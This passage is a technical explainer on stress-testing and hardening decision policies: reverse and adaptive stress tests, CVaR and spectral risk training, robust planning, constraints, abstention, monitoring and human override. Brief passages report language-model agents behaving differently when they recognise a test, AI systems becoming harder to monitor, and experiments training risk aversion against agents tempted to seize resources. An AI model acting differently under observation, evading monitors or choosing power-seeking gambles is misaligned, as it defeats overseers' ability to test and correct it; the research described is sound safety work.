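An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and ends with a verdict. Reverse stress testing starts with the failure and looks for the smallest change that produces it. For B, under limits of ε = 5% and κ = 40, the answer is a boundary:

| Switch rate | Highest cost of an adverse step at which B passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.34 |
| 2% | 2.13 |
| 3% | 2.06 |
| 4% | 2.03 |
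| 5% | 2.00 |

Above a switch rate of 5%, B fails even at the nominal cost of 2. People still have to judge whether conditions beyond this boundary are plausible, but that is often easier than choosing a scenario in advance.

The evaluator needs a common scale to compare the sizes of different changes. Doubling the switch rate may be more likely than a 6% rise in a cost, even though it looks like a larger change. If the 2% switch rate was estimated from 10 switches in 500 steps, the data are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 3.6%. At 3.6%, B passes only if an adverse step costs less than about 2.04. Its margin on cost is then 2% instead of 6%, even though the environment hasn't changed.

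Adaptive stress testing uses probability to find the most likely path to failure. It trains a second policy to choose the disturbances that the tested policy faces, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. For each disturbance, the second policy receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances receive lower rewards. It also receives a large bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty that grows with the distance from failure if it does not. Because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, the highest-scoring run is the most probable failure.

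Searching for the most likely failure avoids a common weakness of worst-case searches, which can return extremely improbable events. Suppose a car has five sensors, each of which fails independently in 1% of trips, and it crashes if two or more fail. A worst-case search may return the failure of all five, which happens once in 10 billion trips, while a search for the most likely crash returns the failure of two particular sensors, which happens in about one trip in 10,000.

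Engineers developed adaptive stress testing for ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. The method found simulated encounters in which aircraft came dangerously close even though ACAS X was working. Engineers can study and correct these cases, but the cases don't provide a collision rate. In the two-policy example, the most likely way for A to violate its limit is a switch at step 1. That path has a probability of 2%, about a quarter of A's total violation probability of 7.8%.

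### What a passed stress test leaves open

Any policy fails if conditions are bad enough. B violates its limit in every run if the switch rate is 100%, but that result doesn't help anyone decide whether to use it. A failure is informative only if there is some evidence that the conditions could occur, from past records, the uncertainty in an estimate or a known physical cause. Testing only conditions that have already occurred is also a mistake, because the worst event on record was unprecedented when it happened.

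An adversarial test can also be milder than a random one. In the CORE-RL car tests, random errors of 5% raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate to 74%, while adversarial changes of up to 6% in the observations left it at 4.7%. This is probably because the researchers scaled the random errors to each sensor's full range but scaled the adversarial changes differently.

Stress tests also depend most on the least reliable part of a simulator, because they increase the time spent in adverse conditions, on which developers have little data. If the simulator makes each adverse step 0.2 points too mild, B's expected utility is 0.7 points too high at a switch rate of 2% and 2.1 points too high at 8%. Duffey recommends checking whether a simulator reproduces known failures and, when this check is weak, treating its results as bounds under the stated assumptions. But a poorly calibrated simulator doesn't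 provide a bound on real performance, because an error of unknown direction can make a policy look better or worse than it is.

Data from the real system can show how far off the simulator is. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, test whether a robot's safety falls short of its model's prediction by more than a chosen margin. In their illustration, an evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 after each step within the margin and by 0.55 after each step beyond it. A score of 20 is enough to reject, at the 5% error level, the hypothesis that the risk of exceeding the margin has stayed at 10% or more. Reaching that score takes 62 steps if all are within the margin, and each step beyond it requires about 12 more within it. The evaluator can check the score after every step without weakening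 the guarantee. The result applies to the conditions so far, and extending it to later, harsher ones requires a limit on how much the risk can grow.

Running more simulations does not test a policy against a type of event that the simulator leaves out. For example, repeated tests of a single Waymo car at a dark traffic signal could not have shown the queue for remote workers during the San Francisco power cut. Language-model agents may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's models did so in some scenarios, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Monitoring agents in use may not make up for these gaps in testing. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that such monitoring relies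 on.

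## Ways to make a policy more robust, and what they cost

After a stress test exposes a weakness, developers can change which behavior is rewarded in training, restrict what the policy may do, or arrange for someone to step in when conditions change. Each remedy protects against only some changes, and most lower the policy's average score under nominal conditions.

### Training on the worst outcomes

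Instead of maximising expected utility, CVaR training minimises the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. It adjusts the policy together with a number η to minimise:

η + (1/α) E[max(L − η, 0)]

For a fixed policy, the expression is smallest when η is the loss exceeded in only 5% of runs, and it then equals CVaR. CVaR is also the highest average loss possible if the probabilities of the runs change but no run becomes more than 20 times as likely, so lowering it limits the harm from more frequent adverse events.

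CVaR training needs more data, because about 95% of runs lose less than η, add nothing to the second term, and so do not help improve the policy. It also ignores differences between policies outside the tail. In the version of the two-policy example with a choice at every step, a policy that is cautious for six steps and aggressive afterwards has the same CVaR as B, 37.6, because its worst 5% of runs are the same as B's. CVaR training therefore does not favor either policy, however much the later steps earn.

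Spectral risk measures reduce this second problem by giving every outcome some weight. With q(u) again the loss a fraction u of the way down the list from worst to best, the objective is to minimise:

∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du

The weights φ average 1 and never increase as outcomes improve. CVaR is the special case with φ = 20 for the worst 5% and 0 for the rest. A common compromise mixes the overall average with CVaR.

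Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, trained such policies from stored records alone. One task was to divide money between American shares, gold and cash. They trained on 16 years of real prices and tested on the next four. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one, and CVaR here is the average score in the worst 20% of periods, so higher is better:

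| Training objective | Average score | CVaR (± spread between training runs) | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 99.97 | 0.80 ± 2.19 | 24.3% |
| 40% average, 60% CVaR | 94.25 | 11.69 ± 15.52 | 21.2% |
| 20% average, 80% CVaR | 84.54 | 30.65 ± 15.93 | 15.3% |
| CVaR only | 87.43 | 33.23 ± 40.60 | 24.5% |

Training on CVaR alone gave the best average CVaR, but the spread was larger than the gain, so a developer who trained once could have seen no improvement. Keeping 20% of the weight on the average gave nearly the same CVaR with much less spread.

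The prices were real, but the policies made no actual trades. Moghimi and Ku's other tests were simulations, with mixed results. In a model of HIV treatment, the mixed objective raised the average score from 71.8 to 76.0 and CVaR from 37.3 to 43.7. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mixed objective lowered the average from 68.3 to 54.2 and CVaR from 56.6 to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the worst outcomes, which rest on few samples, were too noisy to train on.

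Some methods apply CVaR separately at every step, which is simpler but leads to excessive caution. In the two-policy example, CVaR over a single step treats the 2% chance of a switch as 40%. Over all 20 steps, this amounts to planning as if only about one run in 27,000 avoided a switch. The break-even switch damage falls from 9.8 to 0.3, so the policy would avoid the aggressive action even if a switch did very little damage. CVaR over the whole run avoids this problem because its factor of 20 applies only once.

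Developers have also applied tail objectives to language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used one to reduce rare harmful outputs from the early models GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input, so users can change that level without retraining.

### Reaching the far tail

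When α is 0.1%, a sample of 50,000 runs contains only 50 runs in the tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use more of the sample by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to all losses beyond a lower threshold u and extrapolating from it:

CVaR ≈ u + (s / (1 − ξ)) · [1 + ((f/α)^ξ − 1) / ξ]

Here f is the share of runs beyond u, and s and ξ are the scale and heaviness of the fitted tail. With f at 5%, the fit uses 2,500 runs instead of 50. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the fitted shape. CVaR lies 17.4s above the threshold if ξ is 0.4, but only 12.1s above it if ξ is 0.3. The fitting method also requires ξ to be below 0.5, which excludes the heaviest tails.

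This method produced the better of the two option-hedging policies described earlier. In extreme markets, it reduced the average loss and cut the loss exceeded in 5% of cases from 49.22 to 35.46. The advantage remained when Pérez Mendoza and Godin cut the number of training markets from 400,000 to 50,000. They warn that the gain applies within extreme markets and does not mean an equal reduction in overall risk.

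### Planning for the worst transition probabilities

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate of the environment with a set P of transition probabilities that the developer considers possible. Training then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed average:

maximise over π: min E[U], with the minimum over all p in P

Unlike CVaR training, this makes the developer state which changes the policy has to withstand. For the two-policy example, let the set contain every constant switch rate up to some maximum, and add the option of not running at all, which scores 0. Both policies do worst at the maximum rate:

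| Highest switch rate in the set | A's worst average | B's worst average | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.9 | 14.1 | A |
| 3.6% | −0.7 | 1.7 | B |
| 5% | −7.4 | −3.4 | do not run |

The middle row uses the highest rate compatible with the earlier record of 10 switches in 500 steps. B is then certain to average at least 1.7 at any rate in the set. If the true rate is 1%, A would have scored 1.8 points more per run than B.

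Widening the set to 5% makes the plan useless, because it then guards against a rate that is very unlikely given the data and gives up the 8.9 points per run that B earns at the nominal rate. A larger set always extends the guarantee to more cases, but the guaranteed value falls until inaction is the best choice.

Developers can avoid this by letting the set shrink as evidence accumulates. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses sets whose radius halves when the number of observations quadruples. Its algorithm explores by planning for the best case in the set. A robust planner with the same sets would plan as if any untried action led to the worst possible state, so it would stay cautious wherever data were missing.

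### Why protection against frequency does not cover changed weights

CVaR training and robust planning change the probabilities of outcomes but not their scores. If the score gives an outcome zero weight, making it 20 times as frequent still adds nothing to the loss, so training gives the policy no incentive to avoid it.

A policy chosen for robustness can also stop being the right choice when people revise a weight. At the nominal weights, B has the best guaranteed average for switch rates between 1% and 3.6%. If people halve the penalty for switch damage to 5, A scores higher than B at every rate in that range. If they raise the penalty for an adverse step from 2 to 2.4, B's guaranteed average drops from 1.7 to −0.7. Developers can protect against such revisions by including a range of weights in the set, but the wider set makes the chosen policy more cautious.

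When a learner infers the weights from human judgements, focusing on the tail can make errors in those judgements more harmful. Ni and Lai study a learner that sees only comparisons between runs, some of which an adversary has reversed. In their bound on regret, the term for ordinary noise grows as 1/√α and the term for reversed comparisons grows as 1/α. Moving from the average (α = 1) to the worst 5% (α = 0.05) therefore multiplies the noise term by about 4.5 and the reversal term by 20.

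One remedy for false comparisons is to give less influence to those that concern features of a run the learner knows little about, since a false answer does the most harm there. In a test on a small synthetic problem with nine options, 6,000 episodes and 20 reversed comparisons, total regret was about 2,600–2,700 with this method and 5,370–5,500 when the same method gave every comparison equal influence. A learner that ignored the possibility of corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its stated margins of error failed in every trial once the number of reversals reached 80.

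### Limits in place of penalties

A penalty sets a price on harm, so a policy will cause more harm if the reward for doing so rises. A constraint sets a limit instead. With R for the task reward and C for the cost of harm, a constrained Markov decision process has the objective:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ c

Training usually handles the limit c by maximising E[R] − λ(E[C] − c). It raises λ while the average cost E[C] is above c and lowers it while E[C] is below, so the developer only has to choose c. If the limit is 0.1 instances of switch damage per run, policy A fails because it averages 0.33, however much people value output.

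The limit holds only at the event frequency used in training, and it applies to the average cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 20 in the rest meets a limit of 1. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reports that 18 of 175 policies trained in simulation kept their average cost within the limit while their CVaR exceeded it.

Hou and colleagues' method, BCPPO, trains five networks, each on a different random selection of the data, to predict the cost of each action. Where the predictions disagree, usually because data are scarce, the policy receives an extra penalty. They compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks. In 13 of the 30 comparisons, BCPPO was at least as good on both average return and CVaR and better on at least one. In the other 17, it was better on one measure and worse on the other.

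The trade-off was steepest for the one-legged robot:

| Method | Average return | CVaR of cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 773 | 0.013 |
| CPO | 2,341 | 0.015 |
| WCSAC | 3,129 | 0.016 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,498 | 0.099 |

BCPPO's return was 78% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its CVaR was 87% lower. CPO and WCSAC reduced CVaR almost as much while losing far less return, although CPO's return varied widely between training runs. In an object-pushing task, BCPPO had the highest return and the lowest CVaR.

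These tail figures are rough. Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy on 20 episodes, so the CVaR is the highest cost among the 20. The cost itself was an artificial one they designed as a stress test. The disagreement penalty acts only while λ is above zero. On one task, λ was above zero in just 0.1% of the logged updates, so the penalty probably explains little of the result there.

### Priorities in place of weighted sums

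A priority ordering first keeps the options that do best on the most important objective, then chooses among them by the next one. Duffey's acceptance rule works this way, applying the limits first and expected utility second.

A fixed weight can guarantee a priority only if the developer knows how large each penalty can become. Suppose a delivery robot's score drops by 1 for each metre of lawn it crosses and by 50 if it drives at a kerb too high to climb. The robot will cross 30 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but if it would have to cross 60 metres, it will head for the kerb and get stuck.

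Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, tested this case in a simulated town. Their method leaves the trained policy unchanged. It adjusts each path that the policy proposes so as to avoid lawns without adding to the risk of an impassable step, then selects among the adjusted paths in the same order of priority. They ran 60 deliveries three times:

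| Method | Deliveries completed | Metres of lawn per delivery | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 44.3 | 9.24 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums (three settings) | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Priority ordering | 56.0 | 2.60 | 36.9 |

The robot drove about 9 metres further per delivery. In three of the 180 deliveries, the method also steered it into a place that looked good locally but had no way out.

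The priority method's advantage depends on how much the costs vary. In simulated robot-arm tasks, where every run was short and the costs stayed in a narrow range, a well-tuned weighted sum did as well as the priority method. The weighted sum was harder to tune, because it worked only near one setting, while the priority method worked across a ten-thousandfold range.

A strict ordering also has a drawback, since the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second. Jia and How therefore treat options as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. Someone has to choose that tolerance, so the ordering still requires judgement about trade-offs.

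### Abstention and safe fallbacks

Instead of always acting, a policy can hand a case to a person or switch to a simple, safe action when it is unsure. Suppose a correct action scores 1, a wrong one −20 and a request for help −0.5. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability p of being correct satisfies:

p − 20(1 − p) ≥ −0.5

This gives a threshold of 92.9%. If people set the penalty for a wrong action at 40, the threshold rises to 96.3%. The developer can therefore adapt an abstaining policy to changed weights by moving the threshold, without retraining anything. This works only if the policy's confidence is accurate, which is least likely in unfamiliar conditions, such as when the digit-recognition policy is shown pictures of clothing.

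The direct drawback of a fallback is that the policy hands over some of its work. The fallback must also be safe in the conditions that trigger it, unlike the stop-and-ask procedure that Waymo's cars used during the San Francisco power cut.

Proving that such a gate is reliable takes data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many accepted cases an evaluator needs in order to certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of them are correct. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 cases give an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 software tools, takes 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the 10% limit, the requirement rises to 13,407 per group. An institution that wants separate guarantees for many uses may therefore have too few cases to certify a gate that is good enough.

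### Training language models to avoid risk

Developers can also try to train the policy to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose this as a safeguard against AI agents with harmful goals. An agent that values each extra unit of resources less than the last would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of seizing far more. The safeguard works only if the agent remains risk-averse at stakes too high to use in training.

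Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, build on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that tested this. The target was a utility of −e^(−0.01x) for x dollars, at which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered choices in which the risky option could win resources far beyond the size of the world economy. For the model Qwen3-8B, the share of safe choices was:

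| Training | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (altering the model's internal state as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | 70% |

The aversion therefore partly carried over, but even the best of these models took the risky option in about 30% of cases. If its choices were independent, it would have a 97% chance of taking the risky option at least once in ten such decisions, and a single successful rebellion might be irreversible. Nobody could therefore rely on this training as the last safeguard. The failures do not show that the model would rebel, since it was answering questions about imaginary gambles and might have made arithmetic mistakes.

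Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character, without showing them the test's format. When the researchers changed the format, two Qwen models averaged 90% and 95% correct, compared with 46–57% for models trained by the earlier methods. On two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. One Gemma model gave the over-cautious answer on every question designed to check for excessive caution. As an unintended side effect, all four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

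Attitudes to risk can change with the stakes even without such training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk when the gamble was worth $10, and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. The smaller Qwen3 8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The two larger models became more cautious in this case, but a test with only small sums would not have revealed the change.

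### Monitoring and its delay

Remedies chosen before deployment rest on assumptions about event rates and weights, so someone has to check whether these still hold. A sequential test does this for an event rate by comparing two explanations, that the rate is unchanged or that it has doubled. After N events in a period when the old rate predicts m, the evidence for doubling is:

evidence = 2^N · e^(−m)

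Each event doubles the evidence, and time without events reduces it. If the operator raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

If the rate has doubled, N is about 2m, so each event adds on average ln 2 − 0.5 = 0.193 to the logarithm of the evidence. Reaching evidence of 100 to 1 (ln 100 = 4.61) therefore takes about 24 events. As a check, observing 24 events when the old rate predicts 12 gives evidence of 103 to 1.

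The alarm comes after about 12 weeks for a minor fault that used to occur once a week, but after 12 years and 24 accidents for a fatal accident that used to occur once a year. A tenfold increase in the rate triggers the alarm after only three or four events, but that is still too many if each is a catastrophe. Monitoring therefore cannot be the only defence against catastrophic events. Accepting evidence of 10 to 1 halves the delay but raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as 10%.

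Operators can shorten the delay by counting warning signs that are more common than accidents, such as near misses. If 50 near misses occur for every accident, 24 near misses accumulate in about half the average time between accidents. This works only if near misses and accidents increase together.

Abstaining policies need monitoring too, because a certificate for a gate assumes that later cases resemble the ones used to obtain it. Priye and colleagues found that precision, the share of accepted cases that are correct, fell to 0.753 under an outdated certificate when 30% of the traffic was outside the gate's intended scope. A check with 2,000 probes caught few of the smaller shifts, which are hard to detect partly because of sampling error. If 95% of accepted cases are correct, an estimate from 2,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so a fall of that size could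 easily be due to chance.

### Human override and re-evaluation

Monitoring many runs reveals a change in the rate slowly, but a person watching a single run may be able to stop it as soon as something goes wrong. How much this helps depends on how fast and how reliably the person acts. In the two-policy example, suppose someone can stop policy B after a switch, and that the remaining steps then score 0:

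| Override | B's expected utility | Violation probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 2.0% | 37.6 |
| After 15 adverse steps, always works | 9.4 | 0% | 29.2 |
| After 5 adverse steps, works 90% of the time | 12.8 | 0.2% | 16.0 |
| After 5 adverse steps, always works | 13.2 | 0% | 9.2 |

Reducing the delay from 15 steps to 5 cuts CVaR by 20 points. If 10% of overrides fail, about a third of that improvement is lost, because runs with failed overrides make up much of the worst 5%. The average barely changes. No override can recover the 10 points that policy A loses at the moment of the switch, so faster intervention can't replace caution when the harm is immediate.

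The reliability with which people stop a policy in routine drills can be an overestimate for an event that affects many copies at once, because the same few people then have to stop them all.

Before deployment, operators can use the boundaries found in sensitivity analysis and stress tests to set triggers for a new evaluation. For B, these boundaries are an adverse-step cost of 2.13 and a switch rate of 5%, or lower values if both increase. The switch-rate trigger should apply when the upper end of the estimated range reaches the limit, because waiting for proof that the rate has crossed it brings back the delay of the sequential test.

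Other triggers for a new evaluation need no statistical test. A new version of the policy, a new group of users, a cut in the number of people available to help, or the first event of a kind missing from the simulator puts the old result in doubt. The operator also has to decide in advance what to do during the new evaluation. Continuing as before leaves people exposed to risk until the evaluation ends, whereas switching to a more cautious policy or a narrower range of uses reduces output, unnecessarily if the alarm was false.
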